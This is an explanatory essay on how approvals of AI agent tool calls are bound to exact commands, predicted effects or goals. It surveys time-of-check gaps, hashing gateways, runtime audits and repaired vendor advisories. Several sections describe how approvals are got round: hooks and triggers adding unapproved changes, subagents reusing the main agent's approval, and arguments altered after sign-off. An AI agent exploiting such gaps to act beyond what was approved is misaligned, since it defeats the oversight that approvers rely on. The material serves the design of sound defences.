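# Binding an approval to a command, its predicted effect or its goal

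## Three things an approval can cover

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that read files, run shell commands, query databases, send messages and change records. Some calls are hard to undo, so many systems stop the agent before such a call and wait for approval. The approver is often a person, but it can also be a second model, as in Auto-review, which OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 needed to reach outside the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of them.

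"Approving the action" can mean agreeing to the exact command, to the command's predicted effect, or to the goal that effect was meant to serve. The distinction usually doesn't matter, because the approved command has the predicted effect and the effect serves the goal. It matters when something changes between approval and execution, and the system must determine whether the approval still applies.

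An approval check compares what is about to happen with a record of what the approver agreed to, who the approver was and what conditions applied. Under literal binding, the approval is valid only for one exact command or tool call with its exact arguments. Under effect binding, it is valid only if the resulting change stays within the change the approver saw. Under intent binding, the approver agrees to a goal, with any stated limits, and leaves the choice of commands to the agent.

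A reviewer can consider the user's goal and still approve only a literal command. Auto-review, for example, weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, but each approval applies to one proposed action.

### Between the approval and the change

The pause works similarly across products. The model proposes a call, and the surrounding software checks it against a policy before running anything. If the call needs review, OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool and gives the application the pending item and a saved copy of the run's state. Once the application approves or rejects the item, the same run resumes from the saved copy. LangChain's widely used agent framework follows the same pattern and gives the reviewer up to four responses: approve the call as it stands,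 edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or answer in the tool's place.

An agent's saved state contains what the agent read before the pause, but the database or web page it read from can change while the agent waits for approval. One of the designs in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* has this problem. When code written by the model reaches a call that needs approval, the software records the method and its arguments and stops. After the approval, it runs the same code again and replays the finished calls from a log until it reaches the approved one, so the code reuses whatever it looked up before the pause.

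An approval can come long after the request. Cloudflare puts the typical wait at minutes for a question that a tool passes to the user, and at "months or years" for approvals in its long-running workflows. Its sample code for an expense claim times out after seven days. LangChain's runtime waits until someone resumes it. LangChain also lets developers write a rule that selects which calls need review, and the software evaluates that rule again on resumption. The developer has to make sure that the rule gives the same result both times, because otherwise the reviewer's answer has no effect.

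The wait ends at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the change. A check made then can take account of everything that happened during the wait, unlike a check made when the approver clicked the button.

The gap between the two has an old name in computer security, time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, then acts on it after it has stopped being true. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AI agent tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work. They went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and marked the task if an early call read something and a later call depended on it being unchanged, which was true of 56 tasks. That figure counts tasks in which a change could matter, not tasks in which something went wrong. Among the runs that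 their agent executed, 12% contained such a gap.

No person was in the loop in those experiments. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the first call and the second was 1.7 seconds. A seven-day approval window is more than 350,000 times as long. Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap to 0.07 seconds by fusing the two calls into a single operation, but that is impossible when a person has to make a decision after the check and before the use. An approval system has to repeat the check at the commit point.

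The gap doesn't require an attacker. Their definition covers any outside process that changes the environment, and such processes are common on the web. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), follow-up work found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its action. In an approval, the facts at risk are its premises, meaning whatever the approver took for granted, such as the content of a file or the version of a record.

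### The three tests

Let *a* be a command and *s* the state of everything that the command reads, changes or relies on. Let E(*a*, *s*) be the effect, the set of changes that running *a* in state *s* would make. Let G be the written goal, including its limits.

A command's effect usually depends on the state in which it runs as well as on its text. In an example from *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a developer approves a command that commits work to a Git repository, and the agent later issues exactly that command. The repository contains a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this hook adds every changed file to the commit. Wang built such a repository and ran the task 20 times. In 45% of the runs, the approved command also committed an edit that the approval did not cover.

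Suppose now that the approver agrees to *a* when the world is in state *s*₀. At the commit point the world is in state *s*₁ and the agent is about to run *a*′, which may or may not be the same command. Each binding gives a different test:

- Literal: *a*′ = *a*.
- Effect: E(*a*′, *s*₁) ⊆ E(*a*, *s*₀).
- Intent: the state that results from making the changes E(*a*′, *s*₁) in *s*₁ satisfies G.

The effect test is a containment check. It passes if every change about to be made is among the approved changes or within their bounds, so an execution that makes only some of the approved changes also passes. The approved changes come from a dry run, which computes what the command would change without changing anything. Wang states a closely related test, E(*c*, σ) ⊆ Perm_G(*c*), where *c* is the call, σ is the state at execution and Perm_G(*c*) is the set of effects that the approval permits. G stands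 for the grant, which is the approval itself, and not for a goal.

The formula for the literal test contains no state, so nothing that happens in the world during the wait can make it fail. The effect test compares the change predicted at *s*₀ with the change due at *s*₁, regardless of which command produces it. The intent test includes neither the original command nor the original preview.

### The unused accounts

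Suppose a company pays a licence fee for every active account on a service. An administrator asks an agent to save on fees by removing accounts that nobody has used for 90 days. The agent writes a command that queries the login records for such accounts and deactivates every match. On Monday a dry run lists 214 accounts, and the administrator approves.

The command does not run until Thursday. By then two of the 214 owners have logged in again, and five accounts that were not on the list have passed 90 days without a login. The query now matches 214 − 2 + 5 = 217 accounts. Here G means that the company's licence bill falls and that no account used in the past 90 days is deactivated. The agent could do any of the following on Thursday.

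| Execution on Thursday | Same command? | Within the approved effect? | Goal satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the approved command (217 accounts) | Yes | No: five accounts were not in the preview | Yes |
| Deactivate the 214 previewed accounts by name | No | Yes: exactly the previewed set | No: two of the accounts are in use again |
| Deactivate the 212 still unused, by name | No | Yes: all 212 were in the preview | Yes |

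Rerunning the command would deactivate five accounts that the administrator has never seen listed, even though it looks like the most faithful option and a system with literal binding would allow it. All five may be as inactive as the others, but one might belong to somebody on parental leave, and the administrator would have removed it from the list on sight. The preview was the opportunity to do that, but those five accounts weren't on it yet.

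Freezing the list is the natural fix, but it is the only one of the three executions that locks out people who are using their accounts. The preview was accurate on Monday, when all 214 accounts were idle. By Thursday two of them were no longer idle, and the effect test cannot detect this because it compares lists of changes, not the reasons for them.

The administrator would probably choose to deactivate the 212 accounts if asked on Thursday morning. Literal binding still blocks this, because a command that names 212 accounts is not the same command as a query, so the agent would need a new approval.

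No binding implies another. The table rules out five of the six possible implications, all except that running the same command always satisfies the goal. The query includes the 90-day condition, so here the same command satisfies the goal as long as the login records are accurate. But suppose that on Tuesday the company moves to a new sign-in system that doesn't update the old records. The two returning owners now log in without the old records showing it, and on Thursday the identical command matches 219 accounts. Running it passes the literal test but violates the goal, because two of those accounts are in use.

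The goal column also depends on how G is worded. If G had required every account unused for 90 days to be gone, deactivating the 212 would fail the intent test, since five such accounts would remain. No execution could then pass both the effect test and the intent test, because the goal would require removing five accounts that the agent may not touch under the containment check. The administrator's original request is consistent with either wording.

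This is a general difficulty with goals. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, point out that an agent cannot observe what a person means to authorize and must rely on instructions, which express it incompletely. In their example, Alice asks for an economy flight for under $250. One agent picks a ticket listed at $235, a later booking step adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, and Alice pays $263. She never specified whether "under $250" meant the listed fare or the final charge, so it is unclear whether the purchase broke her instruction. An intent test can only compare the outcome with the goal as written.

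### Approval under a description

Philosophers of action described the same structure long before there were agents to approve. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, observed that one action can have many descriptions, and that the person acting may know of it under some but not others. In the book's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, which replenishes a house's supply. Asking "Why?" at each step leads from one description to the next, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and the same question leads from running a query to deactivating accounts to saving licence fees. Donald Davidson, following Anscombe, described someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. He considered this a single action, intentional under the first two descriptions and unintentional under the third, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of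 Philosophy's *Action*. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, made a similar point about medical patients: people consent to a proposal as it has been described, and their consent does not automatically extend to its logical implications, its causal consequences or its more specific aspects. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, give the example of a homeowner who tells visitors at the front door that they may come in, but has not thereby agreed to their walking in unannounced in the middle of the night. Similarly, an administrator who approves "run this query" has not, by that alone, approved deactivating whichever accounts the query happens to match on Thursday. Some philosophers prefer an account of consent that doesn't rely on descriptions. *The Permissive Intention Principle* treats consent as dividing possible interactions into those a person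 intends to permit and those they do not. The three tests fit that account equally well, since each divides the possible executions in a different place.

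## Approving the exact command

Software that applies the literal test, *a*′ = *a*, also has to decide which calls count as the same, keep a copy of the approved call that the agent cannot alter, and make sure that one approval leads to only one execution. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway for this purpose, a server between an agent and its tools, and describe it in *Approve What, Exactly?* They call their method "effect binding", but it is literal binding in the terms used here, because the approver signs the tool call with its exact arguments, not the change that follows from it.

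Suppose the administrator's agent has to send its deactivation request through such a gateway. The approval then takes six steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the call in a canonical form, which is a single agreed spelling for all the ways of writing the same call. It adds the user, the agent, the session and an expiry time.
2. It computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the input changes. The gateway uses SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same SHA-256 hash.
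3. It stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
4. The administrator opens the gateway's approval page on a phone that the agent cannot reach, reads the call there and approves it. The phone signs a value computed from the hash, the identifier and a random number that the gateway uses only once.
5. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway checks that the approval is still valid and unused. If the agent sends the arguments again, the gateway hashes them too, and it refuses the request if the hashes differ.
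6. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored copy.

Let C be the function that puts data in canonical form and H the hash function. The hash of the call *a* is *h* = H(C(*a*)), and the phone signs H(C({*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})) along with a fixed label. Here *id* is the identifier, *n* is the random number, and *g* is the hash of any standing grant that the administrator agrees to at the same time. The field names matter because if the gateway joined only the values end to end, identifier 12 followed by number 3 would give the same text as identifier 1 followed by number 23, and a signature for one would also be valid for the other.

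Even if the hashes match, the agent's copy could be altered before the gateway runs it. Executing the stored copy instead avoids this risk.

To check what each part contributes, Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed. When the approval covered a whole session instead of one call, the single-use property still held, but the approval was no longer tied to a specific call. They also ran scripted trials in which the arguments changed after approval. The changed call ran in every trial with session-wide approval and in none with the full gateway.

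A valid signature proves that the administrator's phone signed this hash, but not that the administrator saw this call, because the phone's signing component never displays what it signs. The administrator sees only the approval page, and experiments by Kodathala and colleagues with different approval cards suggest that who writes that page matters a great deal.

### Which calls count as the same

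Models usually send tool calls as JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. The agent might write its request like this:

`{"tool": "deactivate_unused", "arguments": {"notify": false, "idle_days": 90.0}}`

In canonical form it becomes:

`{"arguments":{"idle_days":90,"notify":false},"tool":"deactivate_unused"}`

The second line follows the rules in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which the gateway also uses. The rules require names to be in a fixed order, with no spaces between elements and only one way to write each number, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Without such rules, a request would fail the literal test if the agent sent it again with its arguments in a different order.

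A canonical form can distinguish between too many calls or too few. If it gives different spellings to calls that do the same thing, the system refuses harmless requests. For example, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the one the JSON scheme requires. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would hash differently in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch is inconvenient but safe, because the call doesn't run.

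Merging calls that do different things is more dangerous. The JSON scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 2⁵³. A typical program that reads 9007199254740993 will store it as 9007199254740992. If those were two account numbers, an approval to deactivate one account would match a request to deactivate the other. Rundgren and colleagues therefore recommend writing long integers as text.

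Because of default values, a command's hash may not reflect what the command does. JSON has no default values, so a call that leaves out `notify` and a call that sets it to `false` have different hashes even if the service treats them alike. If the agent leaves it out and the service changes its default from `false` to `true` during the wait, the text and the hash stay the same, but on Thursday every deactivated user gets an email that the administrator never agreed to. A gateway can avoid both problems by filling in every default before it computes the hash, which also lets the approver see the values.

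File paths need similar treatment, because the file that `reports/old.csv` refers to depends on the directory where the command runs. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway turns every path into an absolute one. If it runs the command on its own machine, it also follows symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to other files. It stores a shell command as a list of arguments instead of one line of text, and it rejects any argument that isn't in the tool's definition.

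### The precedent in payments

European banks did something similar before AI agents needed it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), someone making a remote electronic payment must normally see the amount and the payee while authenticating. The authentication produces a code specific to both. The payment provider may accept the code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee invalidates it. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the European Union adopted its position on the planned successor rules on 29 October 2026.

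Dynamic linking works well because the amount and the payee determine most of what a payer cares about. A transfer of €500 to a plumber has much the same effect on Thursday as on Monday. The deactivation query is different because its text doesn't determine which accounts it will match. A command that listed the 214 accounts by name would be closer to the bank transfer.

Even in payments, a code protects only the details it covers. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires a code specific to the total amount and the payees. As worded, this doesn't fix how much each payee receives. Swapping two suppliers' amounts would change neither the total nor the list of payees.

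### When no exact command existed

The payment rules also allow approval in advance. A payer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the provider may then skip full authentication for later payments to that payee, whatever the amount. In a series of recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee, only the first payment needs full authentication. The payer has to authenticate fully to create or change either arrangement.

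Agent products offer standing grants of the same sort, such as a rule that always allows `npm run test *`, which runs a project's tests with any further options. When the user accepts this rule, there is no exact command to hash, so the approval test changes from *a*′ = *a* to *a*′ ∈ P, where P is the set of commands that match the rule.

Wang ran into this problem when designing an approval token, a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. For a standing grant, the token has to contain the text of the rule instead of the command's arguments. The token can then show that nobody has altered the rule, but separate software still has to decide whether a command falls under it, and that software may allow more than the user expects. In one of Wang's tests, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a rule for a single exact commit command, with no wildcard, but it also let through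 the same command with a second, harmless command added at the end.

Kodathala and colleagues keep standing grants narrow by deriving each one from a call that the user has just approved. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant lets it vary within a limit. An amount can vary up to a cap and a free-text message up to a set length, but recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. Each grant covers one tool in one session, for a limited time and number of uses. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more general criterion, under which an "always allow" rule can count as approval of an exact action if the system derives a separate permission for each action from a recorded scope that covers the operation's full input.

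These limits all concern the call's arguments. If the administrator gave a single approval to run the deactivation query every Monday for a year, the approval would fix the query's entire text, but the query would apply to a different list of accounts each week.

### What agent runtimes do

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and pauses it for approval. They wanted to know who, apart from the approver, could change a call between approval and execution. One runtime had no approval mechanism, and they reviewed another only by reading its code, which left eight where they could measure binding.

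A runtime passed if neither someone resuming the paused run nor someone with write access to the storage holding it could change the approved call. It got a partial mark if only someone with write access to the storage could change the call, and it failed if someone resuming the run could. Three runtimes passed, one got a partial mark and four failed.

| Runtime | Result | What happens to the approved call |
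|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The approval covers one call identifier and one canonical set of arguments |
| AutoGen (code approval) | Pass | The runtime executes exactly the code that the approver accepted |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the tool's server during the wait |
| Google ADK | Partial | It rejects mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can write to the session store can change the arguments |
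| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments are in the saved state on resumption |
| Agno | Fail | It runs whatever arguments are in the saved state on resumption |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI (tool-call hook) | Fail | A later hook can change arguments that an earlier hook approved |

The failures differ in severity. Kodathala and colleagues rate the CrewAI gap as low severity, and a gap that only the party resuming a run can use matters less if that party is always the approver. The audit tested the approval features as documented, and a careful development team can add protections, such as letting only a trusted service resume a run. The results do not cover Claude Code, Codex or the coding tool Cursor because Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for these tools but did not carry them out.

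Even a runtime that passed the binding test could let an approval be used more than once. Five of the runtimes, including OpenAI's, keep the record of an approval's use in the saved run. Restoring an earlier copy of the run therefore restores the approval, and the call can execute again. Kodathala and colleagues attribute this to approvals having no one-time number or expiry of their own. They also found no runtime that produces a signed record for an outsider to check; the approvals are stored as unsigned flags in the saved state.

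Santos-Grueiro examined some of the same software and found that LangChain's approval component matches decisions to pending calls by their position in a list. The coding-agent toolkit OpenHands executes every pending action once the user confirms. Neither rereads the approval policy or the outside state when the tool runs.

### Seventeen repaired failures

Such gaps have appeared in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from the vendors of Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw, all for flaws since fixed. Each advisory had to describe an approval or similar permission and a lasting effect outside its scope. Santos-Grueiro excluded forged approvals, errors in parsing commands and four other cases considered debatable. The collection shows which kinds of failure occur, but not how often.

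In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the approval had never covered what the product executed. In some, the display omitted arguments that ran with the command. In others, four standing or reusable approvals did not record the arguments, the command inside a wrapper, the working directory or the machine. In one Claude Code advisory, the user had approved a plugin at a specific commit hash, but the product fetched a branch that had that hash as its name.

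Binding the approval more precisely to the exact command can fix most of these failures. One of the OpenClaw fixes ties the approval to the full list of arguments, the working directory and a hash of the environment settings. Two other fixes add arguments that had been missing from the approver's display.

In the remaining five advisories, circumstances changed after the approval. In one, a user approved the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the script's content changed before it ran, although the command stayed the same. In another, a change to the search path, the list of directories where the system looks for programs, made an approved command name refer to a different program. The other three involved a redirected symbolic link, an edited configuration entry and a queued action that still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

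The fix for the script compares the file with a snapshot taken at approval, so the record includes the file's state as well as the command. This works for a file that the designers know about, but each of the 17 fixes checks a single fact, and a command may depend on many. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking all the relevant premises together at the commit point.

### What a stronger hash can repair

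In Wang's Git experiment, the repository's hook added an unapproved edit to the commit in 9 of 20 runs. The agent had run the command exactly as approved in eight of those runs and with the harmless addition in the ninth. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower, more cautious commit, such as one that named only the source file, but Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the rule.

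Wang distinguishes two ways an execution can violate an approval. The call may not meet the approval's terms because it has different text or comes from a different agent or session. Or the call may meet every term but have an effect that goes beyond what the approval permits. Checking the call can catch the first failure but not the second, because in the second only the effect is wrong.

To test this, Wang replayed recorded runs through the approval token, which covers the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In 18 of 19 cases in the original runs, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) had used the main agent's approval. The token blocked all 18 because the subagent's identity did not match. In the commit experiment, it caught one of the nine failures, the commit with the extra command. In all 20 runs of a third experiment, an approved test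 command had started a process that read a file outside the approval, and the token stopped none of them.

The pattern is more informative than the rates because Wang tested one product, built the environments so that the gaps were present, and decided what each approval permitted by a written policy without asking users. Under a policy that let helpers share the main agent's approval, those 18 runs would not count as failures. But in the eight remaining commits, the approved command and the executed command were identical, so any hash function, however strong, would give them the same value.

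Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Agent Approval Laundering*. Suppose two executions have identical approval records, but the system should allow the first and refuse the second. A policy that uses only the record must allow both with the same probability *p*. Always deciding correctly would require *p* to be 1 for the first execution and 0 for the second, so no such policy can do it. Randomizing the decision or signing the record doesn't change this.

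The missing information is often ordinary. Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with logs of what then ran, using six broad kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Forty records left out at least one kind that appeared in the logs. In one case, a coding agent got approval to install the packages for Vite, a web development tool. The record named the exact command but mentioned no file changes, and the installation then launched another script and wrote a file. When the researchers added what each type of command is generally known to do, the number of incomplete records fell to 17. Adding configuration details available before the decision reduced it to 13.

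The expiry time is the only part of a literal approval that depends on how long the command waits to run. A 24-hour limit on the administrator's approval would have blocked Thursday's run and prevented it from deactivating the five extra accounts. But it would also have blocked that run even if nothing had changed, and it would have allowed a run early on Tuesday that included an account that had passed 90 days overnight.

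## Approving the predicted change

Effect binding checks the changes a command would make, whereas an expiry time only limits the period in which an approved command can go wrong. The software does one dry run for the approver to review and another just before execution, then compares the two.

In the administrator's case, Monday's dry run has to turn everything in the command that depends on circumstances into something definite. "Unused for 90 days" becomes 214 account numbers. A group name such as "contractors" becomes the group's current members, and a missing `notify` argument becomes whatever value the service would use. The administrator reads the result, strikes out anybody who shouldn't be on it and approves the rest. If there is nobody to strike out, the software stores a contract like this:

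```
change     active: true → false
accounts   1007, 1012, 1031, … (214 accounts)
emails     none
valid      one use, until Friday 17:00
```

On Thursday the software resolves the query again and compares the result with this contract. It stops the rerun because of the five new accounts, but the agent would not need a new approval to deactivate the 212 accounts that are still unused.

In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EffectMatch, a runtime that stores such contracts and ties each one to a single execution, a version of the agent's plan and a version of the task's data. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a similar record that also includes the details shown to the user. In both designs the agent proposes an action, but other software creates the record. If the agent wrote the contract or reported the outcome, the check would depend on the agent's own account.

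### Equality, containment and numerical limits

Let E₀ be the approved changes and E₁ the changes about to happen. The software can require equality, E₁ = E₀, or containment, E₁ ⊆ E₀. It can also check only a number, such as |E₁| ≤ 220, where |E₁| counts the accounts affected. On Thursday the three rules give different answers:

| Execution on Thursday | Equality | Containment | At most 220 accounts |
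|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the query (217 accounts) | Refuses: five extra, two missing | Refuses: five extra | Allows |
| Deactivate the 214 by name | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Deactivate the 212 still unused | Refuses: two missing | Allows | Allows |

Equality blocks the execution that the administrator would probably choose, and the only one it allows locks out two people who are using their accounts. Equality makes more sense when changes should only happen together. Suppose the agent's command moves each person's files to a manager and then deactivates the account. If the transfers fail but the deactivations succeed, every change that happens was approved, so containment allows it and the files are left in deactivated accounts.

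EffectMatch requires the actual changes to equal the approved ones, because a check that only looked for unapproved changes would miss an omitted write if all the remaining changes were approved. In one experiment, its developers removed a write from each of 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks and ran each task three times. Ordinary execution saved a wrong result in 354 of the 618 runs. A workflow that discarded its work after any tool error still saved 138 wrong results, and EffectMatch saved none.

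Requiring equality or containment can also block a change over differences that nobody cares about. If the service stores the time of each deactivation, Thursday's changes cannot equal Monday's prediction or fall within it unless the designers leave the time out of the comparison. In one set of shopping tasks, EffectMatch ignored the order of items in the cart and the identifiers the shop assigned to new items.

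A numerical limit doesn't depend on such details, but it would also allow the agent to deactivate the accounts of 220 different people. And it would block the deactivation of 221 accounts even if all of them were idle. Limits suit changes whose size matters more than their target, such as refunds of up to €50, and they can supplement a list.

Strict authorization can block legitimate tasks. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested an authorization system whose strictest setting admitted only actions matching an exact list. That setting lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a looser setting allowed nine or ten more legitimate tasks to be completed than the strict one, and none of the 864 runs had an unsafe effect.

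### The EffectGuard study

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the most direct comparison of approval methods. It introduces EffectGuard, which wraps around an agent's tools and follows the procedure above: a dry run, approval of the resolved effects, and a containment check immediately before execution. The paper calls it "stale consent" when an approved call ends up having a different effect.

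The researchers had language models propose tool calls in four simulated domains, with four tool interface designs in each. Some interfaces accepted what the paper calls dynamic handles, references that the software resolves later, like the administrator's query. Others required concrete objects. Dynamic handles created substantially more opportunities for stale consent.

The models produced 1,377 valid proposals. In about 107 of them (7.8%), the call had an unsafe effect broader than the approved one, whether the approval covered the tool, the session or the exact arguments. EffectGuard blocked all of these effects and no harmless ones.

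Resolving the arguments before approval is an alternative that takes less work. The system replaces the query with 214 account numbers and binds the approval to that exact call. This worked well where it was possible, which was in only 49.0% of cases. It also allowed some unsafe effects when a default value changed or a fixed name pointed to something new. For example, a call to send the file `latest-report` to a client has a concrete argument, but that name might point to a different file by the time the call runs.

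EffectGuard's result of zero comes from controlled domains, where a dry run can cover everything a tool changes. In a company's live systems, the result would depend on how good the dry run is.

### Locks and conditions

The same study tested snapshot locks, which block a command if the underlying data has changed since the approval. The locks stopped every unsafe effect, but they also blocked harmless actions. For example, a lock on the accounts table would block Thursday's deactivation if somebody had corrected the spelling of a surname.

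*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used sixteen infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database, including disabling a former employee's account. Another program changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe and others didn't matter.

In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked every operation. A guard that checked the version number of the affected record blocked 80%. A third guard ignored versions and checked the conditions that made the operation safe, such as whether the employee had left, and it blocked none. None of the three allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared in advance.

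The version guard was reliable only when the software kept the version number itself. When it relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions in a replay of 3,456 proposals led to unsafe writes. Models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which could match the record's new version.

A condition also solves the problem of the two owners who came back, which containment alone cannot detect. The software can combine the approved list with the reason for it in a single database command:

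```
UPDATE accounts SET active = false
WHERE id IN (1007, 1012, 1031, …)
  AND last_login < now() - interval '90 days';
```

On Thursday this deactivates exactly the 212 accounts that are both approved and still unused. The check and the deactivation have to be part of one operation. In Zheng and colleagues' trials, software that checked before writing did no better than software that never checked, because the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the write.

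Even a single command may not be enough if the login times are in a separate table. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the agent deletes a file unless another table contains a reference to it. In each of 100 trials, the deletion went ahead while another program was adding a reference, because the database had read the second table too early. The problem disappeared when both programs had to take the same lock first. In the administrator's case, the login system would have to take the same lock as the deletion command.

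Conditions cover only what somebody thought to write down. The researchers also tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired during the wait, and the condition guard let all five through. The version guard caught three of them because those three happened to change the record's version.

### Sources of a prediction

The most accurate way to predict a change is to make it provisionally. EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo, and records every write. It commits the writes if they match the contract and undoes them all otherwise. In its main example, the agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger (code that the database runs automatically after certain changes) adds a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, but EffectMatch finds the extra write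 and reverses both changes.

A test of EffectMatch used 27 runs of three database tasks, with hidden triggers added to insert an extra write, remove a row or alter a value. EffectMatch refused all 27 runs. A rule that examined only the text of the SQL command allowed them all, although it had caught every unapproved write visible in the text.

A transaction can't undo an email or a request to another server, so before running anything, EffectMatch checks that every way the command could cause a lasting change is either recorded or blocked. It refuses to start if it finds one it can't classify. It also locks the tables involved until the transaction ends. Keeping the accounts table locked from Monday to Thursday would be impractical, so the provisional run suits the final check better than the approver's preview.

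#### Terraform's plan

Many tools have a built-in preview. A well-known example is the one in Terraform, HashiCorp's program for managing servers and other cloud infrastructure. Terraform compares the user's configuration with what exists and prints a plan of the differences. Mintlify's *execution plans*, a guide to this feature, explains that users can save the plan to a file and apply it later.

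The prediction comes from a provider, a plugin for a particular cloud service. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* explains that Terraform has the provider plan each change twice, once before the user confirms and once while applying the plan. Any value specified in the first plan must be identical in the second. The provider then makes the change, and the result must also match every value specified in the plan. According to HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, the code that applies the change receives the differences but not the configuration, which makes it harder for a provider to alter the plan.

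Some values don't exist yet when the user confirms the plan. A cloud service might choose a new server's address only when it creates the server, so the plan marks the address as unknown. Terraform later accepts any value of the right type, so the user has approved an exact change except for the unknown values.

The guarantee depends on the provider. HashiCorp describes the plan as a prediction of the approximate effect, and the provider's reading of the current state as a best effort, since some services have settings that programs can write but not read. If a provider doesn't model a setting, it appears in neither the plan nor the later comparison. According to HashiCorp's *data consistency errors*, when a provider built on Terraform's oldest development kit produces an invalid plan, Terraform logs a warning and continues.

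#### Reading the tool's code

If a tool has no preview, its code may show what it can do. Adam, Lu and colleagues built an analyser for tools written in Rust (*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, 2026). It follows every path through the code and lists the kinds of effect it finds, such as writing files or using the network. To test it, they took a tool that was described as only writing a file and added code that sent usage statistics over the network. The analyser detected the network connection.

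Such a list is much less specific than a preview. The analyser can determine that a tool writes files but not which ones, because the agent supplies the path only when it calls the tool. Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each in an intended version and a harmful one. A policy based on code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one intended version. They handled all six versions correctly by adding small sandboxes inside the tool that check the actual path or destination when the tool uses it.

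The analysis also stops where the tool passes work to a shell, a database or a web service. The deactivation tool passes its query to a database, so the analyser could report at most that the tool contacts a database, and the administrator would not learn which accounts the query would affect.

#### Decoding the command text

Coding agents often write their own shell commands, which have no preview and no fixed tool behind them that could be analysed in advance. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) built a program that decodes such a command, reads any local script it refers to and shows the user the dangerous parts, such as a step that runs code from the internet. If the program can't determine what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable instead of letting it pass.

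Weng tested it on 1,330 risky commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It identified a specific danger in 405 of them and marked 792 as uninspectable. The remaining 133, or 10.0%, passed silently. Most of these wrote files to places that the program classified as harmless.

The second test used 28,798 ordinary commands from a community collection of usage examples. The program marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because they used tools that weren't on its list of trusted tools. A user who saw warnings on that many everyday commands would soon stop reading the warnings.

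Both figures depend on that list. Every command that passed silently used a trusted tool, so a shorter list would let fewer risky commands through but mark even more ordinary ones as uninspectable. Better decoding can improve both figures somewhat. Weng had already reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, mainly by changing the program to detect writes outside the user's workspace.

### Why no predictor works for every command

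Even a much better decoder would have to leave some commands unclassified because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can correctly predict, for every script, whether it will deactivate account 1007. For any program Q that doesn't touch the accounts, someone could write a script that runs Q and then deactivates account 1007. This script deactivates the account if and only if Q eventually finishes, so a perfect predictor could be used to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

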